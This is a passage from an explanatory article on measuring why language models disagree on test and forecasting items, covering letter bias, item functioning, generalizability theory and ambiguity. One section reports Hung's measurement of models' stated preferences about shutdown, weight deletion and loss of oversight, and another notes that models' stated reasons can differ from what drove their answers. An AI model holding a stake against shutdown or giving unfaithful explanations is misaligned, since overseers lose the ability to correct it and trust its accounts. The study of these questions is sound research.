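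Patterns appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed, because a draw that favours answer "B" then favours it on every question. They also appeared when the questions shared worked examples, because Llama-3-8B tended to copy their answer letters. So if an evaluator runs models A and B once each with a single seed for the whole test, the models' disagreements may look systematic but change with the next seed.

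Ali then gave 24 models 500 questions from MMLU four times, moving every option by one letter each time. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of this pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order.

A simple remedy is to count an answer as right only if the model gets it right in all four orders. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference will do so at most once in 256 questions. This rule removed most of the pattern, and the rest disappeared when Ali kept only one from each group of closely related models. Models may still share knowledge gaps, since the test would usually have missed a second skill half as strong as the first.

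Moving the options changes both their letters and their positions. To separate the two, Luo, Jiang and colleagues kept the options in place and reassigned the letters. The 18 models they tested stuck with the same option 57% of the time and with the same letter 19% of the time. Because the options didn't move, some of the 57% could reflect a preference for a position, so an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of content needs to vary both letters and positions.

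### Differential item functioning

Test designers check items for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of getting an item right depending on their group. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* distinguishes DIF from "impact", which is a real difference in ability between the groups. Suppose that ten models from one developer and ten from another both average 70% on a test, but on one item the first group scores 80% and the second 30%. Because the groups have the same average, a difference in overall ability can't explain that gap, so the item is worth examining.

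Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to translated benchmarks. They compared language versions of a test using the same hundred or so models, so the results concern translation and not differences between models. They estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language, then put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least as anchors. They then checked whether each of the other items was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty.

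On average, DIF appeared in 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and in 31.8% of those in Global MMLU. For Swahili, the Global MMLU figure was 69%. These percentages exclude the anchor items, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If the anchors have no DIF, the share of all items with DIF is about 36% in MGSM and 24% in Global MMLU.

A DIF flag doesn't show whether anything is wrong with an item, or what. *Validation of the patient activation measure in patients at discharge from hospitals*, a Swedish study of a health questionnaire, states that DIF is evidence of bias only if its cause is irrelevant to what the test measures. The statistics can be identical whether or not the item is biased. A mathematics problem is biased if it is harder in Swahili because the translator garbled a sentence, but if one developer's models do badly on a question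 about Swedish tax law because they have read little Swedish, the difference comes from a real gap in their knowledge.

To tell them apart, the evaluator can write new items that change one thing at a time. If the tax question has an unusually long correct option and length caused the gap, shortening that option should close it. If knowledge caused the gap, it should reappear on other questions about Swedish tax, with different wording and the answer under a different letter.

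The method also depends on its anchors. If one group leans towards "yes" and the correct answer to most of the anchors is "yes", that group will look more able than it is, and sound items whose correct answer is "no" will appear biased against it. It therefore helps to balance the correct answers among the anchors, and to check whether the flagged items share the same correct answer before looking for a difference in knowledge.

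## How much of the disagreement comes from each source?

Rerunning two models shows how much chance affects their answers, and rewording an item shows how much the wording does. An evaluator can compare these effects with each other, and with the remaining difference between the models, by measuring all three in one experiment. The standard method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963.

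The theory comes from testing people. An employer who watches someone work for an hour wants to know how well that person would do on other tasks, on other days and with other observers. To find out how safely the employer can generalize from that hour, the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) suggests having, for example, five junior service members perform the same tasks on two occasions in front of different observers. Bayerl and Paul's *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* applied the same idea to disagreements among people who label texts.

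### Splitting the variation into components

For AI models, the evaluator puts every item to every model in every wording, several times each. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Each answer is then the overall average plus eight adjustments:

| Component | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Item | Every model gives higher answers to some items than to others |
| Wording | One wording raises or lowers every answer |
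| Item-by-wording | One wording moves every model's answer to a particular item |
| Model | One model gives higher answers across the board (its constant offset) |
| Model-by-wording | One wording moves a particular model's answers to every item |
| Item-by-model | A particular model answers a particular item higher or lower than the item and the model's offset would predict, in every wording |
| Item-by-model-by-wording | One wording moves a particular model's answer to a particular item |
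| Run | The answer changes when the same model gets the same prompt again |

A component's size is the variance of its adjustments. When models A and B answer the same item in the same wordings, the item, wording and item-by-wording adjustments affect both equally, so they cancel out of the gap between the models.

A Council of Europe text on testing illustrates the item-by-model interaction with two test-takers. John does especially well on items 1 and 2, while Mary does especially badly on item 3 but especially well on item 17. You couldn't predict these patterns from the students' overall ability or the difficulty of the items.

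In the unemployment example, the gap between A and B averaged 45 points over five wordings. Suppose A's forecasts are also 5 points higher than B's on average across 100 varied questions. Then 5 of the 45 points come from a constant offset and the other 40 are specific to this question. The offset may come from a general lean towards yes or a general belief that things change quickly, but either way it isn't evidence that the models disagree about this labour market in particular. Any substantive disagreement about a particular question has to be in the part of the gap specific to that question, which is called the item-by-model interaction.

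What counts as an offset depends on the other items. If all 100 questions were about the same country's economy, A's pessimism about that economy would raise most of its answers, and subtracting the offset would remove the belief the evaluator was looking for. Offsets can also be large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored company earnings calls. Constant differences between models made up 33.4% of the variation, about as much as noise and differences between models on particular calls combined (32.2%).

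### The reliability of a gap on one item

Let I be the item-by-model variance, W the variance of its interaction with wording, and E the variance between runs, which statisticians call the residual. The evaluator uses v wordings, runs each one r times, and subtracts the models' average gap in those same wordings. The reliability of the difference between two models on an item is then

reliability = I / (I + W/v + E/(vr))

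The variance of the observed gap is twice the denominator, because each model contributes its own adjustments. The variance of the lasting part of the gap is twice I, so the twos cancel when we divide the second variance by the first. The result is the same shrinkage factor as for selected gaps, with the noise split into wording and chance. At a reliability of 0.20, an observed gap of 40 points should average 8 points with new wordings and new runs.

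Suppose that I = 4, W = 6 and E = 10, in squared points on some rating scale:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.75 |

Running one wording twelve times helps rather little, and even a million runs would raise the reliability only to 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, because repeating a wording does not reduce W. Twelve calls reduce the run noise by the same amount however the evaluator divides them among wordings, so it is always best to use as many wordings as possible. Anand found something similar when looking for the cheapest way to score models with AI judges. At every budget he examined, adding questions and judges was better than repeating a judgment.

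Repeating some prompts is still useful, partly because a repeat takes only another call, whereas a new wording must be checked to make sure it keeps the original meaning. Repeats are also needed to separate W from E. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses patients, models, templates, answer formats and other factors, but it can't separate the two because it has only one observation for each combination. A sensible compromise is to repeat each prompt in a small pilot, estimate the components, and then spend most of the budget on new wordings.

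The estimation starts from the noise and works upwards. With the numbers above, four wordings and three runs of each, it would go as follows:

1. The runs of the same prompt have a variance of 10, which is E.
2. The evaluator averages the three runs and looks at how the item-by-model adjustments vary between wordings. Their variance is 9.33. Run noise accounts for 10/3 = 3.33 of this, which leaves 6 for W.
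3. The evaluator averages over the four wordings as well. The adjustments now have a variance of 6.33 across items and models. Wording and run noise account for 9.33/4 = 2.33, which leaves 4 for I.

In real data the subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance, which usually means the component is too small to detect. Researchers then report it as zero. A technical fault can also produce a false zero. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies. If no one had noticed, the judges would have appeared to give the same answer every time.

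The estimates are also imprecise when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.251 for differences in safety between five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Three other reasonable ways of handling the data gave 0, 0.37 and 0.58. An evaluator who compares two models can make the estimate somewhat more precise with many items, but the result describes only that pair.

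### A worked case: what models say they prefer

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated these components for questions about AI welfare. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and loss of memory between conversations, in five prompt formats, five times each. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another. The analysis needed a complete set of scores, so Hung excluded three models with missing scores, including Claude.

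Hung standardized the scores within each model and format, which removed constant offsets. For the remaining five models, I was 0.028, W was 0.196 (with prompt formats in place of wordings) and E was 0.328. The formula then gives these reliabilities for a model's preferences over the 15 outcomes:

| Formats | Runs of each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
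| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

Doubling the number of formats helped more than doubling the number of runs, which made little difference. Hung would have needed about 38 formats to reach 0.80. W made up 88% of I and W combined, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data where the format had no effect, so the small sample doesn't explain W's dominance.

These averages hide large differences between outcomes. Models' preference for keeping or losing human oversight had a reliability of 0.89, so the models differed on it in much the same way whatever the format. Four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, had an estimated reliability of zero. To interpret a disagreement on one item, an evaluator should therefore estimate the reliability for that item, or at least for similar ones, rather than rely on the average for the whole set.

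Hung's formats differ far more than paraphrases do, so W here probably includes differences in what the prompts ask as well as how they ask it. The formats also fell into groups. Two that involved choosing between outcomes produced almost identical average rankings (a correlation of 0.99), but the choice format had a correlation of only 0.01 with one threshold format and −0.29 with another. The projection to 38 formats assumes that each new format is drawn independently from a wide range, so thirty more versions of the choice format would add much less than thirty varied formats.

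The evaluator therefore has to decide which wordings count as versions of the same question, and researchers use different rules. Messing requires every version to keep the same task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, are stricter. They allow typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. A stricter rule will usually make W smaller and the reliability higher, but the result covers fewer of the ways people might ask the question.

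### Why shares of an average mislead about single items

Published studies often report each component as a percentage, and the percentages can seem to contradict each other. Messing split the variance of scores on two benchmarks. On MMLU, he tested three models on 200 questions with four wordings, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, the item-by-model interaction made up 10.5%, and all terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7%. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three AI judges decided whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judges made up 43.8% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction 16.7%.

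A reader might conclude that most of the disagreement between the safety judges arises because some are stricter than others. For single responses that is wrong, because Messing's percentages describe the average over all responses, and averaging shrinks each component by a different factor. A strict judge is strict on all 141 responses, so only the number of judges reduces the effect of strictness, by a factor of 3. A judge's reactions to particular responses partly cancel out across the 141, so averaging reduces that component by a factor of 3 × 141 = 423. Multiplying the shares by these factors gives the components' relative sizes on a single answer:

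| | Share of the average's variance | Factor | Relative size on a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate: judges' strictness | 43.8% | 3 | 131 |
| AILuminate: item-by-judge | 16.7% | 423 | 7,064 |
| MMLU: models' overall accuracy | 6.7% | 3 | 20 |
| MMLU: item-by-model | 10.5% | 600 | 6,300 |

Values in the last column can be compared only within a benchmark. On a single response, the judges' reactions to that response vary about 54 times as much as their general strictness does. The difference between single items and the average is most extreme for run noise. Messing describes it as large on single items, but it contributes less than 0.5% to the variance of the average because the average covers thousands of runs.

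The 2.7% for prompts doesn't convert into a single figure because it combines terms with very different factors. The term for a wording that helps on every question is divided by 4, while the term for a wording that helps on a particular question is divided by 800. The 2.7% also leaves out the component that matters most for a split, which is the effect of a wording on one model's answer to one item (W in the formula). Messing's model includes only interactions between two things at a time, so this effect ends up in the error term. Wording could therefore cause many of the splits between models despite the low figure.

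The share from each source also depends on the choice of wordings. In a fifth version of the prompt, Messing forgot to ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses ran on until they were cut off. He excluded that version because it broke his rule about answer formats. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt terms would have made up 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

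*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. That is far more than Messing's 2.7%, but the two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues split up the variance of individual right and wrong answers, without averaging them first. Their changes included typos, merged words and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases. They also ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes chance variation and is, as they point out, an upper limit.

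The shares also depend on which quality researchers measure, even when the models and prompts are the same, so a pilot on one type of item is a poor guide to the shares for another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Variation between runs explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in number.

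### When the overall score is the target

A benchmark designer who wants to rank models treats the constant offset as signal and the item-by-model interaction as noise. Anand took this view in analysing 350,000 judgments. He had nine AI judges score the responses of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) three times, and estimated how reliably the scores separated the systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the system-by-item variance was 0.286, more than six times the variance between systems (0.044).

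Some of the 0.286 is probably luck, because Anand repeated only the judging, not the responses. If a system happened to write a poor response to one question, all the judges would have marked it down every time, and the analysis would have counted the low scores as a stable reaction of that system to that question. Estimating the item-by-model interaction properly requires several responses from each system to each question.

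Anand's main result is a limit like the 0.40 in the invented example. Some judges favour some systems on every question, and asking more questions doesn't reduce this. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of MT-Bench scores under his scoring guide would stay below 0.80, even if the judge came from the six current models on the panel. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a measurement taken from models' internal activity had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it to 0.021, and unlimited versions of the surrounding prompt to 0.541.

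*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the judges take turns as a remedy. To keep the number of judgments low, each response gets only one judge, but strict and lenient judges score equally many responses. The test used MT-Bench, with five models and five judgments per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when a single judge did all the scoring, and in 20% when the judges took turns.

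An evaluator who only needs average scores could rotate wordings across items in the same way, without running more prompts. Interpreting a split on a particular item requires testing that item with several wordings, because with only one wording per item, W stays at full size in every gap, however many items there are.

### Reliable gaps with the wrong cause

High reliability means that a gap will probably reappear with new runs and new wordings, but it doesn't show what causes the gap. If one model tends to pick the longest option and the other doesn't, their answers to an item with one long option will differ in every wording, and that difference is part of I.

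More careful measurement doesn't necessarily bring the answers closer to the truth. Anand compared a small design (10 articles and one AI judge) with a large one (50 articles and nine judges) on article summaries that experts had rated. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The large design identified the experts' top three systems only slightly more often than chance.

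The effect of an ambiguous item depends on how the models interpret it. If each model picks a reading at random on every run, this adds to E and lowers the reliability. If the wording tips one model towards a reading, it adds to W. But if A always chooses one reading and B always chooses the other, the effect goes entirely into I, and the split looks perfectly reliable. This may happen fairly often, because models tend to split on items that also divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts who labelled political texts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% where the models disagreed.

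The unemployment question could be such a case. The gaps between A and B under the five wordings had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the noise variance of the average gap is 4.9²/5 = 4.8. Suppose the average gaps across the 100 questions have a standard deviation of 15 points after the evaluator subtracts the offset, and the other questions are about as noisy as this one. The reliability is then (225 − 4.8) / 225 = 0.98, and about 39 of the 40 points specific to this question should reappear in a new test. They would reappear just as reliably if A were forecasting the unadjusted unemployment rate and B the seasonally adjusted one, because none of the five wordings specifies which rate to forecast.

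## Did the models read the question in the same way?

If two models forecast different measures of unemployment, their answers can differ and both be right. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute and have a test for it.

### Removing the disputed term

The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel can settle the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel always faces him.

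In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gave a general definition. A dispute over a sentence is verbal if the two sides disagree about what some term in it means, and the dispute arises entirely from that. His test, the method of elimination, works like this:

1. Both sides stop using the term.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
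3. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly substantive. If they don't, it was verbal.

The test works well for ordinary terms. Two people who come to agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but agreeing on what "killed" means won't settle whether Oswald killed Kennedy. The test can fail for very basic terms, because there may be no other words for stating the dispute.

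In the unemployment example, the evaluator replaces "the unemployment rate" with the name of one of the two official series. The forecasts are again averages over five wordings with ten runs of each:

| Series named in the question | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 33 | 45 |
| Seasonally adjusted | 48 | 33 | 15 |
| Unadjusted | 78 | 65 | 13 |

B had apparently been forecasting the adjusted series and A the unadjusted one, since neither forecast changes when the evaluator names that model's series. About 30 of the 45 points came from this difference in reading. The other 15 are a disagreement about the same number.

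Testing both series is useful because a model can also hedge between readings. If B had given both readings equal weight, it would have answered 49% to the original question, and its forecast would have moved 16 points whichever series the evaluator named.

Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties as well as the sentence. Suppose a third model, like B, interprets the original question as referring to the adjusted series, but answers 60%. Its disagreement with B isn't verbal, even though the question is ambiguous. An evaluator who discards every split on an ambiguous question will lose some real disagreements.

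Chalmers also considers a version of the squirrel story in which both people use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. They then mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong about what that is. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because settling the meaning would end it. Forecasting questions often work this way. Both models may be trying to forecast whichever rate the evaluator has in mind, and the one that misidentifies that rate will get a worse score even if its beliefs about the economy are just as accurate.

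Sometimes the evaluator wants to study the meaning of a word. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples, and the ambiguous return policies in DRIP-R are similar. Two models might disagree about whether a shirt tried on once is "unused", and a customer's refund depends on the answer.

An evaluator shouldn't call a disagreement merely verbal just because someone can think of two ways to read the question. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* notes that anyone who makes this charge against philosophers bears a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. With models, the charge is easy to check, because the evaluator can change the question and ask again.

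### Readings the evaluator hasn't thought of

The evaluator could name both series only because they knew that there were two. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a language model look for the possible readings. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" refers to the US. A model then answers the question several times under each clarification, and its uncertainty splits into two parts:

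H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

Here Y is the answer and C is the clarification. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. For yes-or-no answers, it runs from 0 bits (always the same answer) to 1 bit (an even split). I(Y; C) measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, which Hou and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the question is clear.

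In an invented example, a model answers yes half the time to each of two questions. Each question has two equally likely clarifications:

| | Yes under clarification 1 | Yes under clarification 2 | Total entropy | Due to ambiguity | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Question 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rerunning the original questions would not distinguish these two cases. The model's answer to the first question is fairly firm once its meaning is specified, while its answer to the second is uncertain under any reading.

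Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked the ambiguous questions. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ambiguity term reached 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for the entropy of the answers to the original question. With the dataset's own clarifications it reached 0.90, so the method's weak point seems to be finding the right readings. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

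When two models disagree, an evaluator can give both the same clarifications of the question and compare their answers under each one. If the answers converge every time, the models had probably read the question differently. If the disagreement remains, either it has another cause or the clarifications leave out a possible reading.

### Paraphrases that settle the ambiguity

Evaluators often have a language model write the paraphrases for a rewording test. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this can remove the ambiguity before anyone has measured it. A model has to understand a question to rephrase it, and may settle on one reading in the process. For example, it might turn the unemployment question into "Will the headline jobless rate be above 5%?" The headline rate is usually the adjusted one, so A's forecast might fall, and the evaluator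 would attribute the change to wording.

Their test used questions about photographs, and some of the questions didn't make clear which object they referred to. The researchers reworded each question and used how much a small model's answers varied to pick out the ambiguous ones. The AUROC was 0.708 with small mechanical edits and 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions freely, about the same as without any rewording (0.644). The paraphrases even made the answers to ambiguous questions vary less than they did without rewording.

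Their remedy is to use a program that edits the question by fixed rules, without interpreting it. It might swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", replace "who" with "which person", or put "Hey so" in front. Having a language model apply the same rules was slightly worse in all four comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.040.

The method is still rather weak at detecting ambiguity. Its AUROC averaged between 0.61 and 0.64 across four datasets, with models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues compared it with four other methods, but not with clarification ensembling. In one test it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. In many of these, the model seems to have picked the most prominent object in the photograph and stuck to it. The method also flagged 46 of 180 clear questions as ambiguous, almost half of which asked the model to count something.

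The missed questions are a bigger problem for someone comparing models. When A and B each stick to their own reading of a question, testing one model at a time won't reveal the ambiguity, which shows up only when the two are compared.

### Do models split where people do?

A split between models may therefore be a sign that the question is ambiguous. Two studies from 2026 disagree about how often it is.

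Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 models disagreed most on political texts that also divided human coders. The coders were the three authors, all PhD students with no training in the specific tasks. For each text, the researchers took two of the coders and called the text clear if they agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model's label with the third coder's, and repeated this so that each coder served as the third. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

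Some of that drop could be due to chance agreement, because many categories were rare and a model that always answered no would also do better on the clear texts. The models' disagreements with each other are harder to explain this way. In the seven more reliable tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which all three coders agreed and about 27% of the others.

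Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and coding rules are a shared source of disagreement. Their best evidence is that when they clarified one study's rules, people and most of the recent models agreed more. But they tried this on only one task, and two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

Boustanifar and Mansouri reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave seven models, each from a different company, the question-and-answer sessions from 1,946 earnings calls that large American firms held in 2024. The models scored each call on 13 measures. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52 across the measures. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity.

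The researchers reasoned that if the models disagreed because managers had been unclear, analysts and investors should be divided too. But the models' disagreement was unrelated to the spread or errors of analysts' later forecasts, or to bid-ask spreads, trading volume or the variance of returns. The researchers also gave the models an explicit counting rule, which should have left little room for interpretation, but it produced the lowest correlation of all (0.23). They take these results as a sign that much of the disagreement comes from the models and not from the texts.

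The two studies differ more on why models disagree than on how much. Their figures are roughly comparable, because kappa on yes-or-no labels equals the correlation between the labels when two coders answer yes equally often. In Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable tasks, every model except Mistral 7B averaged an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders. In the less reliable tasks, the range was 0.29 to 0.44. An average correlation of 0.52 is broadly consistent with these figures, although it measures agreement between models rather than between models and people.

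Weaker models explain only part of the conflict. Boustanifar and Mansouri used cheap models from 2025, but Nakamura and colleagues' list also included small models from 2024, and most of those agreed with people about as well as the newer ones did. Boustanifar and Mansouri later rescored 250 calls with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026. The correlation between the two companies' models changed as follows:

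| Measure | Earlier models | September 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Counting rule | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The counting rule improved most because the earlier models had been bad at counting. They had to count names, organizations, places, dates, durations, percentages and sums of money, and divide the total by the number of words. OpenAI's model found a median of 12 items per call and Google's found 100. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice the true number. DeepSeek's model estimated its word count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation across all seven models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

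So the rule was clear, but the models couldn't carry it out, which makes the result weak evidence about ambiguity. It also fits with the two small models doing worse with longer instructions. Clarifying a question helps only if the model can follow the clearer version. For a counting task, giving the models a program that counts would probably help more.

The scales may also matter, since a numerical scale shows the difference between a model that would score a text 0.6 and one that would score it 0.9, while a yes-or-no label hides it. But some of the differences in scores look like differences in how the models read the question. The prompt for political risk instructed the models to return 0.00 if a call contained no explicit reference to it. Two models returned 0.00 for more than 99% of calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12 to 42% of them.

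One of these calls was Best Buy's in November 2024, in which managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave it 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave it 0.00. The models differed on whether tariffs count as political risk. If we apply Chalmers's test and bar that term, it's hard to find anything they still disagree about. One could check this by asking both models how much the managers expected tariffs to affect prices.

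This example also shows the limits of the market test. Stock analysts never had to decide whether tariffs are a political risk or what "integrity" means. Vague statements from managers about next year's profits might have divided the analysts, but a vague definition in the researchers' prompt couldn't have. The lack of a link is therefore evidence that unclear managers didn't cause the models' disagreement, but unclear questions still could have. A direct test would have people score the same calls using the same definitions, which Boustanifar and Mansouri didn't do.

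Unclear questions probably cause many of the splits in both studies, and failures to carry out the instructions cause others. A split is a good reason to inspect a question but doesn't prove that it is ambiguous. The models' stated confidence doesn't help identify which splits to trust. When both models in a pair were more confident than usual, their average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than the 0.52 overall.

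Some questions will stay ambiguous however carefully the evaluator rewrites them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice in such cases, once as if every ambiguous text belonged to the category and once as if none did. An evaluator can do the same for the rate of disagreement, counting every ambiguous question as a disagreement and then counting none. In the earlier table of 100 yes-or-no questions, A and B split on 16. Suppose that ten of the 100 are ambiguous, including six of the splits. Then A and B disagree on at least ten questions, the clear splits, and at most 20. The maximum is higher than 16 because A and B may also disagree on the four ambiguous questions to which they gave the same answer.

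### Judging the reasons behind an answer

When two people label the same text differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or both labels may be defensible. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own explanation.

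In one pair, the first sentence is about a newspaper's price for preprints, which might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators chose all three labels:

| Label | Explanation | Judgments a month or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | The price is five dollars | All four rejected it, including its author |
| Contradicts | The price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Its author and one other rejected it, and two accepted it |
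| Neither (two annotators) | The text gives only the lowest price | All four accepted both versions |

The apparent three-way split was one defensible label and two errors. Across the dataset, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors by this definition, and removing them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this increase comes from the procedure itself, which is most likely to remove unusual labels. Annotators may also have dropped a defensible label after seeing that nobody else had chosen it. Still, plenty of variation remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair that at least one annotator still stood by.

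Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models. An evaluator could ask A and B for a short reason with each answer, remove the names, and have new runs of both models judge whether each reason supports its answer. The possible results have different likely causes:

| Judgments by new runs | Likely cause of the split |
|---|---|
| A rejects its own earlier reason | A's answer was a slip |
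| Both models accept both reasons | The question has two readings, or the evidence is mixed |
| Each accepts only its own reason | The models differ in belief, or each is firmly committed to its own reading |

In the unemployment example, A's reason might be that the rate usually rises by half a point in winter, and B's reason might be that the adjusted rate is only 4.7%. Comparing the two reasons shows that they are about different series, so the evaluator can specify which series the question means and ask again.

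That last step is necessary because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash justified one of its answers about the river and the salt flat by a standard that it did not apply when the question was reversed. Models can also give different reasons for similar answers. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the models' sentiment scores agreed closely, but their justifications for those scores were only moderately similar. Models may still be reasonable judges of reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the explanations, and 46 of the 100 labels it rated lowest were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. The best rule based on the other annotators' judgments found 47 errors.

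### Who should clarify the question?

Since models can find ambiguous cases and write clarifications, an evaluator might leave the whole job to them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tested this approach in a project on mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 categories, such as types of teaching move. The researchers had six models from different companies apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new remarks, then tried several ways of using the models' disagreements to improve it.

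They judged each codebook by how well the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks:

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, with experts checking some of the changes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised by a model after experts answered questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Revised by a model after experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% |
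| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, each expert spent a little under three hours labelling 60 disputed remarks without seeing the models' labels. The gains were largest for the categories the models had disagreed about most.

The model working alone had the same disputed cases and the models' reasons for their labels, but made no improvement. He and colleagues suggest that it could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose. The unemployment question has the same problem. Models can discover that there are two series, but if the question doesn't specify one, they can't tell which the evaluator meant.

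The better codebook took more than the experts' three hours. They had already finished their six months of work on the same categories, and someone new to the data might have given less useful reasons. The study also covers only one project with two experts, and it measures accuracy as agreement with them, so a model could score better by learning their conventions without learning anything more about tutoring.

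## Would careful judges settle the question in the same way?

Once the unemployment question names the seasonally adjusted series, models A and B are forecasting the same series. But a resolver, who may be a person or an AI system, still has to look up the figure and use the resolution criteria to decide whether the answer is yes. If two careful resolvers could reach different verdicts from the same criteria, two models with the same beliefs about the economy could also predict different verdicts.

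### How each part of a rule can fail

A forecasting question has an event, a deadline, a named source and, ideally, instructions for edge cases.

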